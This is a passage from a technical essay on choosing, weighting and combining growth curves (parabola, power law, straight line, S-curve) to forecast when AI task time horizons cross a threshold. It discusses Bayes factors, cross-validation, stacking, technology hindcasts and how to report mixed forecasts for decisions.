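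| 0.1 | 1.1 | 53% |
| 0.4 | 2.0 | 67% |
| 1 | 2.0 | 67% |
| 3 | 0.86 | 46% |
| 10 | 0.27 | 21% |
| 100 | 0.027 | 3% |

The data are the same in every row. Even the most favorable width, about 0.6, gives the parabola odds of only 2.2 to 1.

A standard deviation of 10 builds strong assumptions about growth into the prior, though it may seem a cautious way to express ignorance. It gives about three quarters of the probability to bends larger than 3 in either direction. A bend of 3 would shrink a doubling time of 131 days to about six weeks within a year, and a bend of −3 would have the horizon falling by then. The parabola loses weight because this prior puts most of its probability on curves that nobody expected.

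The prior hardly affects the estimate of the bend. Widening the prior from 1 to 10 raises the posterior mean of $c$ only from 0.64 to 0.72, while the Bayes factor falls more than sevenfold. A forecaster who finds that her fitted curve is robust to the prior may therefore wrongly assume that the curve's weight is too.

Maurice Bartlett pointed out the effect in 1957 in a comment on a paper by Dennis Lindley, and it is named after both. *Analogy making as the basis of statistical inference* (2025) argues that it is a paradox only to someone who believes that a very wide prior represents a lack of knowledge. Both Steel and *The Bayesian Way* (2025) stress that more data do not remove the problem. Once a prior is wide, doubling its width halves the Bayes factor, whatever the sample size. Villa and Walker also conclude that no rule for changing the prior odds to compensate for a growing width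 makes an infinite width workable.

Infinitely wide priors are harmless for parameters that all the curves share, because the arbitrary constant they introduce cancels in the Bayes factor. The height of the trend today could be such a parameter, but a bend or a ceiling cannot. Some priors in this debate were never meant for weighing curves, such as the normal prior with a standard deviation of 10 that Ge and colleagues gave every parameter of their S-curves and exponentials. Such a prior may have little effect on the best-fitting curve, but it would change a marginal likelihood by an amount that depends on each parameter's units.

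The effect is milder when the prior is on a blow-up date. With the earlier approximation $c \approx v/(2T)$, 2.8 doublings a year and the same estimate of the bend, a uniform prior on blow-up dates 2 to 10 years from the middle of the data gives odds of about 3.5 to 1 for the blow-up curve over the straight line. Extending the range to 50 years cuts the odds to 1.7 to 1. As the range widens further, the odds approach even instead of zero, because a curve that blows up in the distant future is almost a straight line today. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) likewise describes a case in which the Bayes factor can stay finite as the prior widens, depending on how the limit is taken.

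The odds also depend on which way the prior lets the curve bend. If the forecaster rules out a slowdown in advance and keeps only the positive half of the prior with standard deviation 1, the odds for the parabola almost double, to 3.9 to 1. Steel suggests judging a prior by what it implies for quantities that people can interpret. For a growth curve, the forecaster can draw parameters from the prior, plot the resulting horizons and check that she would have considered most of them possible.

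### Scores that measure prediction

Predictive scores such as ELPD-LOO depend much less on the width of the prior, because each prediction uses parameters already narrowed down by all the other observations. Differences between these scores are not log Bayes factors, even though the scores are measured in logarithms of probability. Moss's four curves differ by at most about 6 points, and treating that gap as a log Bayes factor would give a Bayes factor of $e^6$, or about 400, which would nearly eliminate the worst curve.

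This reading is wrong, because the two quantities answer different questions. The logarithm of the marginal likelihood can be written as

$$\ln p(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}),$$

which scores each observation using only the earlier ones. The first prediction comes from the prior alone, and the next few still depend on it heavily. A wide prior predicts them badly, which is another way to understand the Bartlett effect. ELPD-LOO predicts every observation from all the others, so its total is not the probability of the data under any prior.

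A difference in ELPD also has sampling error. If $d_i$ is the difference between two models' scores on observation $i$, the standard error of the total difference is $\sqrt n$ times the standard deviation of the $d_i$. With 3,000 observations, a lead of 6 points averages 0.002 per observation. If the $d_i$ have a standard deviation of 0.11, the standard error is also about 6, so the lead could easily be noise.

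*Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* (2015) compares models of radon levels, one of which beats another by 10.2 points with a standard error of 5.1. Exponentiating 10.2 gives odds of more than 20,000 to 1, although the difference is only two standard errors. In another example, the gap between two models came from poor predictions for only 10 to 15 people, who had not switched wells despite high arsenic levels. A few unusual tasks could similarly decide a comparison of growth curves.

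Even the standard error may be too small. Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, simulated data from known processes and compared the estimated error with the actual one. The estimate was unreliable when the models made similar predictions, when the data contained outliers that the models didn't fit, and when there were few observations. Growth curves fitted to METR's data make similar predictions, and the number of systems is small even though the number of task attempts is large. Sivula and colleagues conclude that leave-one-out scores cannot reliably detect small differences in small samples. The curves may therefore differ in predictive accuracy even if their scores are nearly tied.

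### Leaving out the future

Leaving out one system's results tests interpolation, because the systems released before and after it remain in the data. A forecast can use only earlier data. *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models* (Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari, 2019) proposes a test with the same restriction. The analyst fits the model to the first $L$ observations, predicts the next $M$, and records the log of the probability the model assigned to the observed values. She then adds one more observation to the fit and repeats the process until the data run out.

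They applied both tests to 98 annual measurements of Lake Huron's water level. The leave-one-out score was −88.9, while predicting each year only from earlier years gave −93.5. For a record of the cherry blossom in Japan that goes back to the ninth century, the scores were −2340.3 and −2345.7. In their simulations, leave-one-out scores were too optimistic for every model that wasn't constant, especially those with a trend. Some of that optimism would cancel when comparing two curves, but in both examples it is nearly as large as the entire 6-point gap among Moss's curves.

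This method is hard to use for AI because there are too few frontier systems. Bürkner and colleagues required 20 years of data before the first prediction for Lake Huron and 100 for the cherry blossom. With 14 systems over two years, a forecaster who fits the first eight and predicts three at a time gets four forecasts, only two of which have no systems in common. Each forecast looks about five and a half months ahead, while the 250,000-hour threshold in the earlier example is 31 to 117 months away.

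In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind on 38 language models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups and tested each method on every group after the first, fitting it each time to all the earlier groups. The most accurate method used the release date to predict a general capability score, and that score to predict the benchmark result. Its typical error for frontier models was 8 percentage points, against 12.5 for predicting the benchmark directly from the date. They warn that these errors are probably noisy because the comparison includes so few data points.

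The study is more useful for choosing what to extrapolate than for choosing the shape of the trajectory. All four methods that used an intermediate score extended it along a straight line, so the study did not compare that line with a parabola or a curve with a ceiling.

### Why good short-range forecasts are not enough

In the earlier example with a 12-hour horizon, steady doubling every 4 months and the 10% rule differ by only 0.12 doublings after eight months. If individual systems scatter around the trend by 0.4 doublings, one new system changes the log odds between the two curves by only about 0.04 on average. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 70 systems, all released in that month. By month 31, the two curves are 6.6 doublings apart.

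A record of accurate forecasts eight months ahead is therefore almost no help in choosing between these curves at 31 months. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) similarly warns that AI systems that forecast well over short periods may not do so over longer ones.

The right curve may also be missing from the candidates. Connell, Billig and Phillips (2022), in *Does Bayesian Model Averaging improve polynomial extrapolations?*, tested this with ten noisy points from a function that becomes infinite at $x = 1$. The points lay between 0 and about 0.32, where polynomials fit well. They weighted polynomials of different degrees by marginal likelihood, but neither the individual polynomials nor the weighted mixture extrapolated successfully. A cubic that matches the function closely near zero gives 4.6 at $x = 0.9$, where the true value is 46. The same method worked much better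 on a second function, which declines smoothly towards zero. The marginal likelihoods ranked the polynomials by how well they described the early data, and it was impossible to tell from those data which kind of function had produced them.

### Where prior weights come from

When the Bayes factor is close to 1, the posterior weights are close to the prior ones. A factor of 2, about the highest possible for the parabola in the example above, raises a prior weight from 5% to 10%, or from 45% to 62%. Hilton's limit for superexponential fits was about 5%, and Lifland originally gave superexponential growth 45%, so even if both accepted the same Bayes factor, they would still disagree about as much as before.

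Prior weights also need an interpretation, since no simple formula is literally true of AI progress. Steel treats them as beliefs about which models would be useful proxies for the real process. On this view, giving the parabola a weight of 30% means believing there is a 30% chance that it will be the most useful guide over the forecast period. The same curve can therefore deserve different weights in a one-year forecast and a ten-year forecast.

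It makes sense to assign weights to kinds of growth before dividing them among individual formulas. Equal weights on Moss's four curves give half the total to acceleration, and adding a doubly exponential curve would raise that to three fifths without any new argument for acceleration. Applying Steel's distinction between uncertainty about theories and uncertainty about how to specify them, a forecaster would first divide the weight among steady growth, acceleration and levelling off, then divide each share among the formulas for that kind of growth.

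Causal arguments, such as those about automated research and limits on computing power, can set the curves' prior probabilities. If a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that AI will substantially speed up research before a threshold, and an 80% chance that growth would then accelerate, that route alone adds 32 percentage points to her prior probability of acceleration. If she will then fit her curves to METR's trend, she should not also raise this figure because the trend has steepened since 2024, as that would count the evidence twice.

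Expert judgment is another source, but the judgments of experts who have studied the same few plots are not independent. Experts can also share a bias with the models. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods for extending technology trends, describes a comparison of expert forecasts and statistical models for the costs of six energy technologies. All the methods tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred.

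### Hindcasts for 62 technologies

Past technologies offer evidence that does not come from AI plots at all. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected annual costs and production volumes for 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminum, solar panels and beer. The series were 10 to 39 years long. They then compared six proposed laws for how the cost of one unit falls:

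| Law | What drives the fall in cost |
|---|---|
| Moore | Time, with cost falling exponentially |
| Wright | Cumulative production |
| Lagged Wright | Cumulative production a year earlier |
| Goddard | Annual production |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Cumulative and annual production |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production |

They tested the laws by *hindcasting*. For each technology, they picked a past year, fitted each law only to the earlier data, and forecast the cost in every later year. They repeated this from different starting years and measured the error in the logarithm of cost. They then pooled the errors and fitted a statistical model that allowed for larger errors at longer range and for some technologies being harder to predict than others.

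Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's law was worse at short range, while Moore's law and the Sinclair law were somewhat worse at long range. The Nordhaus law fitted past data well, but its errors on later data were so large and inconsistent that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. They attribute these errors to overfitting and suspect that the extra parameter in the Sinclair law had a similar effect. Differences between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between the laws.

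Wright's and Moore's laws are hard to separate because production usually grows exponentially. If cost falls as $e^{-mt}$ and cumulative production $x$ rises as $e^{gt}$, then $t = \ln x / g$ (up to a constant), and substituting gives

$$\text{cost} \propto x^{-m/g}.$$

This is Wright's law, so it and Moore's law imply each other as long as production keeps growing at the same rate. If production suddenly grew faster, only Wright's law would predict a faster fall in cost. AI forecasters face the same ambiguity with calendar time and computing power, because the time horizon has risen steadily with both.

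Later work supports the main result. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) treated Moore's law as a random walk around an exponential trend and applied it to 53 technologies. After rescaling, the forecast errors for different technologies and time spans followed roughly the same distribution. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) again found Wright's law only slightly better than Moore's. Forecasts from the two laws usually erred in the same direction, and few forecasts covered the longest range.

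These results support a substantial prior weight on steady exponential growth when choosing AI curves, and some suspicion of extra parameters. They are much less useful for dividing the remaining weight, because none of the six laws levels off at a finite ceiling or goes to infinity at a finite date. Nagy and colleagues also cite evidence that information technologies, the part of their sample most similar to AI, improved faster than exponentially over long periods. They suggest that Moore's law is therefore a reasonable approximation only over short periods.

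### Whether AI belongs in this reference class

The usual objection is that AI is too different from these technologies for their record to matter. None of them could do the research that improved them, whereas AI might. The measurements also differ. Nagy and colleagues included a technology only if its unit stayed the same throughout and the data covered at least ten years without a gap. METR's series would be too short, since it began with a system from 2019, and it may not be consistent, since it has moved to a new set of tasks. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) argues that a crossing date is meaningful only if the observations are comparable and the uncertainty includes changes in the measuring instrument. An exponential fall in the cost of aluminum also doesn't imply an exponential rise in a time horizon, since the shape of a trend depends on its scale.

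A reference class can inform a prior without being a close match. Nagy and colleagues pooled data on technologies as different as beer and transistors, assuming that the same kind of process governs them all and only the parameters differ. Many people had thought computers were a special case too, but the study found that information technologies followed the same kinds of law as the others, though they improved faster. A forecaster who rejects every reference class still needs prior weights, and would have to base them entirely on her causal arguments and intuition.

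A forecaster can include her doubt about the reference class in the calculation. Suppose she would give steady exponential growth a weight of 80% if AI resembles past technologies in the relevant way and 30% if it does not. If she considers the two cases equally likely, the prior weight on exponential growth is 55%. If she puts the chance of resemblance at only one in five, the weight falls to 40%. The objection about self-improving research affects the forecast through that chance and through the 30%, which has to come from the causal arguments.

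## How should forecasts from different curves be combined and reported?

Once each curve has a weight, a forecaster can combine their forecasts. If $T$ is the crossing date and $w_k$ is the weight of curve $k$, the combined chance of crossing by date $d$ is

$$P(T \le d) = \sum_k w_k\,P_k(T \le d),$$

where $P_k$ is the chance under curve $k$ and the weights add up to one. In *Bayesian model averaging*, the weights are the curves' posterior probabilities, which come from their prior weights and marginal likelihoods. Steel presents this as the step that Bayesians already take for parameters. They average over a parameter's possible values instead of picking one, and here they do the same for the curve.

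### Three sets of weights on Moss's curves

We can approximate each curve's chance of reaching a 125-year horizon by a given date if we again treat Moss's dates as normally distributed. The parabola's mean date is mid-December 2029, with a standard deviation of about 11.2 months. The end of 2030 is 12.5 months, or 1.11 standard deviations, after that mean, so the parabola has an 87% chance of crossing by then. The same calculation gives 70% for the power law and about 0.5% for the straight line. The S-curve almost never crosses, so its chance is approximately zero.

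With equal weights, the combined chance of crossing by the end of 2030 is

$$\frac{0.5\% + 87\% + 70\% + 0\%}{4} \approx 39\%.$$

The table repeats this for other years and weights. The second set of weights gives 0.7 to the straight line and 0.1 to each of the other three curves. The third gives 0.45 each to the parabola and the power law, and 0.05 each to the other two curves.

| Crossed by the end of | Equal weights | Mostly straight line | Mostly accelerating |
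|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 6% | 2% | 11% |
| 2029 | 21% | 8% | 38% |
| 2030 | 39% | 16% | 71% |
| 2031 | 52% | 32% | 87% |
| 2032 | 69% | 74% | 94% |
| 2033 | 75% | 89% | 95% |

The chance for 2030 ranges from 16% to 71% across the columns, although they all use the same data and fitted curves. If a forecaster publishes only the combined figure, readers see a number that mostly reflects her weights but can't see the weights themselves. If she also publishes the weights and the chance under each curve, readers can quickly substitute their own weights. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* gives the example of someone who believes in superexponential growth and has no preference between the parabola and the power law. For that reader, the chance by the end of 2030 is 78%.

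The normal approximation matters less than the weights. Replacing it with a log-normal distribution, shifted to match the means and the asymmetric intervals, leaves the parabola at 87% and raises the power law to 75%. The result with equal weights rises from 39% to 41%. None of these figures account for errors in the human times, because Moss's intervals leave them out.

### Two peaks and a misleading average

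With equal weights, the distribution of crossing dates has two peaks. The parabola and the power law together produce one around the start of March 2030, and the straight line produces another in June 2032. The probability per month dips in mid-2031 to about 60% of its level at the first peak.

The S-curve again makes the mean date infinite. Without the S-curve, the mean falls in late December 2030, but that date describes none of the curves well, as it is a year after the parabola's mean and a year and a half before the straight line's. The median is also a poor summary. With all four curves it falls in late 2031, near the dip, where there is so little probability that a small change in the weights moves it by months.

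The chance of crossing by a given date avoids these problems. It is always between zero and one, and it treats "never" the same as "later". A short table of these chances also shows the slow stretch between the peaks, and it can show that the ranking of two sets of weights changes with the date. In the table above, equal weights make an early crossing more likely than the mostly straight mixture does, but by 2032 the order has reversed, because equal weights put more weight on the S-curve.

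Some forecasters average the dates themselves, which loses this information. *Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2018) compared methods that combine single predictions with methods that combine whole distributions. Combining single predictions got the average right but could produce a distribution with a strange shape, because the method was not designed to match the shape.

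### What averaging does when no curve is true

Posterior probabilities of curves make literal sense only if one of the curves is true, which statisticians call the *M-closed* case. In the *M-complete* case, a true model exists but is too unwieldy to use, so the analyst uses simpler ones. In the *M-open* case, the analyst knows that the true model is not on the list and cannot write it down. AI forecasting is M-open, since forecasters do not believe that a simple curve such as a parabola generates AI progress. *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024) notes that standard averaging software nevertheless assumes the M-closed case.

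A small example shows how averaging can go wrong. Suppose two curves without free parameters each predict 100 results. Curve A gives a probability of 0.8 to what actually happened in 52 cases and 0.2 in the other 48, while curve B does the reverse. Their records are almost equally good. But each result multiplies the odds by four in one direction or the other, so A's lead of four results gives odds of

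$$4^4 = 256 \text{ to } 1.$$

If both curves start with equal prior weights, averaging gives curve A 99.6% of the weight. But assigning every result a probability of 0.5 would have produced better predictions than either curve.

As data accumulates, Bayesian model averaging almost always ends up putting all its weight on the curve closest to the truth, meaning the one that gives new data the highest average log probability. This is desirable if one of the curves is true, but otherwise the forecaster becomes certain of a wrong curve. *Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support* (2023) cites theory and experiments showing that the weight concentrates on one model too readily, even when several models predict about equally well.

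METR's data cover too few systems to force the weight onto a single curve soon. But if forecasters collected many more measurements at short horizons, the weight could concentrate on whichever curve best describes the past, even though they would have learned little about which one best describes tasks that take years.

Even with ideal weights, a mixture of curves may not match the truth. *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* (Yoo, 2018), a comment on the 2018 paper, repeats that paper's warning that a weighted mixture cannot reproduce every kind of truth. In the earlier worked example, the wait for 250,000 hours was 57 months with steady doubling and 31 months under the 10% rule. If the true reduction is 5%, the wait is 42 months. Whatever the weights, a mixture of the two original curves puts its probability around 31 and 57 months and relatively little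 around 42.

### The polynomial test

Connell and colleagues used two known functions in their test of averaging, one that blows up at $x = 1$ and one that declines smoothly:

$$g_1(x) = \left(\tfrac12 + \tan\tfrac{\pi x}{2}\right)^2, \qquad g_2(x) = \left(\frac{1.3}{1.3 + x}\right)^2.$$

One study fitted polynomials of degree 0 to 6 to ten points with random errors of 5%, then averaged the fits to forecast a new measurement at each of two targets. The near target, at 0.38, was 20% beyond the last data point, and the far one, at 0.64, was twice as far from zero as that point.

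They mainly wanted to know whether an interval holding 68% of the probability contained the new measurement 68% of the time. For each target, they generated 100 data sets and counted how often the interval contained the measurement, then repeated the count with 20 different values of the new measurement.

For $g_1$, the forecasts from every polynomial, and their average, were too low and overconfident. The error grew with distance from the data. Between the last data point and the far target, the true function rises from about 1.1 to 4.2, faster than any of the fitted polynomials. Raising the degree as far as 100 did not fix this. Averaging could not correct the error either, because every forecast being averaged was too low.

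For $g_2$, averaging did better than the straight line or the polynomial of degree 6, but worse than the parabola. The straight line had the highest marginal likelihood, but its intervals were too narrow. The polynomial of degree 6 fitted the data most closely, but its intervals were too wide, especially at the far target. The parabola's intervals were almost exactly right, though a forecaster could not have known from the data to choose it. The average's characteristic fault was that its narrow intervals missed too often and its wide ones contained the answer too often. At the far target, its intervals meant to hold about 80% of the probability contained every measurement.

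The test supports averaging as protection against choosing the wrong curve from a reasonable list. Averaging does not protect against a bad list, because a mixture's chance of crossing always lies between the lowest and highest chances among its curves. For Moss's far threshold, no weights on his four curves can put the chance of crossing by the end of 2028 above the parabola's 15%. If AI research were about to accelerate towards a blow-up before then, every such mixture would be too low, as the polynomials were for $g_1$.

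### Stacking

*Stacking* chooses weights by how well the mixture predicts, without asking which curve is true. Yao and colleagues extended it from single predictions to whole distributions. Their method finds the weights that maximize the mixture's leave-one-out score, in which $y_{-i}$ is all the observations except $y_i$:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\sum_k w_k\,p(y_i \mid y_{-i}, M_k).$$

The sum over models is inside the logarithm, so the score evaluates the mixture. In the example of 100 results, the mixture assigns the observed result a probability of $0.2 + 0.6w$ in 52 cases and $0.8 - 0.6w$ in the other 48, where $w$ is curve A's weight. The score is highest when $0.2 + 0.6w = 0.52$, which gives curve A a weight of 53% instead of 99.6%.

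Yao and colleagues also compared the methods on simulated data. In one experiment, the outcome depended on 15 variables, but each candidate model could use only one of them. Stacking predicted best in this M-open problem, even with small samples. In a second experiment, the largest candidate was the true model. Most methods found it given enough data, but Bayesian averaging did not, because it is sensitive to the priors on the parameters. Stacking is largely insensitive to them.

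*Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) adopts stacking for the same reasons. In the method it studies, a language model writes the candidate statistical models. There is no reason to expect the true model among them, so the paper replaces the usual weights with stacking weights.

Stacking, however, weights curves by how well they predict held-out observations, which is a poor guide to a distant extrapolation. *Limitations of "Limitations of Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for model selection"* (2018) explains that leave-one-out scoring assumes that future data come from the same distribution as the observed data, but a horizon of 125 years is far outside the range of METR's data. If two curves predict the existing results identically, every division of weight between them gets the same score, so noise determines the division. In Moss's case,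 shifting all the weight from the straight line to the parabola raises the chance of crossing by the end of 2030 from under 1% to 87% but barely changes the fit.

Small samples make this worse. Yao and colleagues found that leave-one-out estimates were poor when there were fewer than five observations per parameter. A three-parameter curve fitted to 14 AI systems has just under five, if each system counts as one observation. Korenblit's weight for the broken line came from stacking, so he was right to be cautious about it. Stacking also can't account for arguments about automated research or limits on computing power, which Bayesian averaging can at least include through the prior weights.

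### Equal weights and fertility forecasts

Equal weights need no data, cannot fit noise, and have a good record in forecasting. In *Synergy in fertility forecasting*, Shang and Booth (2020) compared them with three alternatives for averaging six extrapolation models of birth rates by mother's age in 17 countries. They set the weights using forecasts made before 1992, then tested the averages on data from 1992 to 2011 at horizons of one to 20 years.

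One alternative weighted each model by the inverse of its past forecast error. Another based the weights on BIC to approximate Bayesian averaging. The last discarded models that performed worse in statistical tests and weighted the rest equally. The table gives the median errors across the 20 horizons, where lower is better. The interval score penalizes wide intervals and intervals that miss the outcome.

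| Method | Error of central forecast (×100) | Interval score (×100) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 1.00 | 5.24 |
| Worst single model | 1.24 | 6.74 |
| Equal weights | 0.96 | 5.11 |
| Weights from past forecast errors | 0.96 | 5.11 |
| Equal weights after discarding models | 1.07 | 5.32 |
| BIC weights | 1.10 | 5.70 |

Equal weights and error-based weights both beat every individual model, with central forecasts 4% to 23% more accurate. The gains came mostly at horizons beyond seven years. At a one-year horizon, equal weights gave an interval score of 1.25, worse than the best individual model's 0.80. Shang and Booth attribute BIC's poor result to its reliance on how well a model fits the past, which is not a good indicator of how well it forecasts.

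The study's long horizons make its results encouraging for AI forecasters, but it had two advantages that they lack. Its models were about equally accurate, so the choice of weights mattered little. In an example for England and Wales, the error-based weights all lay between 0.13 and 0.23. The series also went back to 1950 or earlier, so Shang and Booth could calculate separate weights for each horizon from past forecasts at that horizon. AI forecasters have almost no record of five-year forecasts for calculating such weights, and their curves range from a plateau to infinity.

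An equally weighted forecast also depends on which models the compiler includes. Three of the six fertility models were versions of the same method, so that method received half the total weight. It happened to be the most accurate method, which must have improved the combined forecast.

### Near-duplicate curves

Adding near-duplicate curves changes the combined forecast for Moss's threshold without adding any evidence about AI. If a forecaster adds two more accelerating curves whose forecasts almost match the parabola's, and weights all six curves equally, the chance of crossing by the end of 2030 rises from 39% to 55%. If she instead adds two near-copies of the straight line, the chance falls to 26%.

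Bayesian averaging has the same problem unless the priors correct for it. Yao and colleagues drew data from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and gave the analyst eight candidates with means from 1 to 8. They then added extra copies of the candidate with mean 4. With 15 observations averaging exactly 3.4, the candidate with mean 3 is ahead of the one with mean 4 by

$$\exp\left(\frac{15\,(0.6^2 - 0.4^2)}{2}\right) \approx 4.5 \text{ to } 1.$$

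Four extra copies are therefore enough to give the worse candidate more total weight than the better one. In their simulation, the predictions from averaging got worse as copies were added, but those from stacking hardly changed, because a copy adds no new mixtures for stacking to choose from.

Connell and colleagues had the same problem with their polynomials. Beyond a certain degree, the forecasts and marginal likelihoods are nearly constant, so if they had included polynomials up to degree 100, dozens of almost identical ones would have dominated the average. They therefore stopped at degree 6. Climate scientists had the problem with about 40 overlapping models. According to *Quantifying the Quark Gluon Plasma* (2021), measuring how strongly these models were correlated was essential for setting their weights.

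The simplest correction for growth curves is to divide the weight among kinds of growth first, as suggested in the previous section. If steady growth, acceleration and levelling off each get a third, and the parabola and the power law split the acceleration share, the chance by the end of 2030 is 26%. Adding two near-copies of the parabola to the acceleration group raises it only to 28%. The number of formulas the forecaster tried no longer matters much, but she still has to justify the three equal shares.

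### One larger model

Yao and colleagues would ideally build one larger model that contains all the separate ones instead of combining them, an approach Draper calls continuous model expansion. The rule that each doubling takes $r$ times as long as the last is already such a model for steady, accelerating and slowing growth. Near-duplicate curves cause no trouble because they are neighboring values of $r$. The 5% reduction that the mixture of two curves nearly missed is $r = 0.95$.

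The forecast then depends on the prior on $r$, as it depended on the weights before. In the earlier example, steady doubling from 12 hours in March 2026 reaches 250,000 hours in December 2030. Ignoring uncertainty about the current doubling time, the chance of crossing 250,000 hours by the end of that year is therefore roughly the probability that $r$ is 1 or less. If a forecaster's distribution for $r$ is normal with a standard deviation of 0.05, that chance is 50% when the distribution is centered on 1 and 84% when it is centered on 0.95. Present data would give her little basis for choosing between those two centers.

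This model also has no ceiling. She could add a parameter for one, but early data would barely constrain it, and larger models are harder to fit. In one of the 2018 paper's experiments, a model that estimated the weights and parameters together took about 30 times as long to run as stacking and predicted less accurately in small samples.

For a long-range forecast, a larger model is still preferable where one parameter naturally connects the plausible curves, as $r$ does. Separate curves with explicit prior weights are better for mechanisms that differ in kind, such as a ceiling set by limits on computing power. Stacking is most useful as a check at short range, where forecasters can soon test its weights against new measurements.

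### Disagreement and unlisted curves

A combined figure can hide disagreement between the models, which may be the most important finding. Steel describes a study by Durlauf and colleagues of whether capital punishment deters murder. Depending on the assumptions, the estimated number of lives saved per execution ranged from −63.6 to 20.9. The midpoint is about −21, which would suggest that executions lead to more murders. The US National Academy of Sciences instead concluded that there was no evidence for or against deterrence, and the spread of estimates was critical to its case.

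Averaging can also settle apparent disagreements. Early studies of why some countries grow richer than others tended to consider few models. Some concluded that only the quality of institutions mattered, and another that trade mattered most. Later studies averaged over many more models and found roles for institutions, trade and geography. Combining the answers made sense because these explanations could all be partly right, but the straight line and the S-curve cannot both be right about whether AI ever reaches a 125-year horizon.

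The other objection is that a mixture gives no probability to any curve left off the list. *Quantifying the Quark Gluon Plasma* calls it hopeless even to enumerate all possible models. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, points out that extrapolating trends assumes continuity and cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus. An S-curve on the list covers only plateaus of a particular shape, and none of Moss's four curves covers a sudden jump.

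A forecaster can reserve some weight for unlisted curves without claiming to know what they predict. If she reserves 20% and divides the rest equally among Moss's four curves, the listed curves contribute 31 percentage points to the chance of crossing by the end of 2030. The reserved weight contributes between 0 and 20 points, so the combined forecast is a range from 31% to 51%. The size of the reserve is also a judgment, but readers can see it and change it.

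### Scenarios and decisions

The alternative to a mixture is to report each curve's forecast as a separate scenario, without weights. This avoids the bogus precision that Cox feared, but readers then supply their own weights, usually without noticing. Some will treat the middle scenario as the forecast, as users of the 1980 oil projections did with the reference scenario, and others will pick the scenario that suits them.

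A mixture is more useful than a set of scenarios when a decision depends on the probability of a single event, because scenarios don't provide that probability until someone assigns probabilities to them. Suppose a government can spend $10 million now on preparations that would prevent $50 million of damage if AI reaches the 125-year horizon by the end of 2030, and that are worthless otherwise. Preparing pays on average if the chance is above 10/50, or 20%. The chance is above that threshold with equal weights and with mostly accelerating weights, but it is only 16% in the mostly straight mixture.

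When people cannot agree on weights, they can also calculate the break-even weight, at which the decision would change. If the parabola and the power law share their weight equally, the combined chance passes 20% once they have about a quarter of the total weight. The officials then need to agree only on whether accelerating growth deserves more than a quarter. Hilton's limit of 5% for superexponential fits is well below that, and Lifland and Jurkovic's original weights of 45% and 40% are well above it, so this decision would depend on their dispute. If the break-even weight were 2% or 80%, all three would give the same advice.

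Scenarios are more useful when nobody can defend a set of weights, or when different curves call for different actions. Steel cites work on policy evaluation that similarly separates cases where the analyst can attach probabilities to a policy's effects from cases where she cannot. If safety rules take two years to write, a regulator who aims to have them ready by the average crossing date of late December 2030 will be a year late if the parabola's central forecast is right. If the straight line's is right, the rules will be ready 18 months early and may be out of date when they are needed, and if the S-curve is right, they will never be needed. Considering each case separately may reveal a first step worth taking in all of them, such as collecting the information the rules would require. The regulator can take that step before anyone has agreed on the weights.
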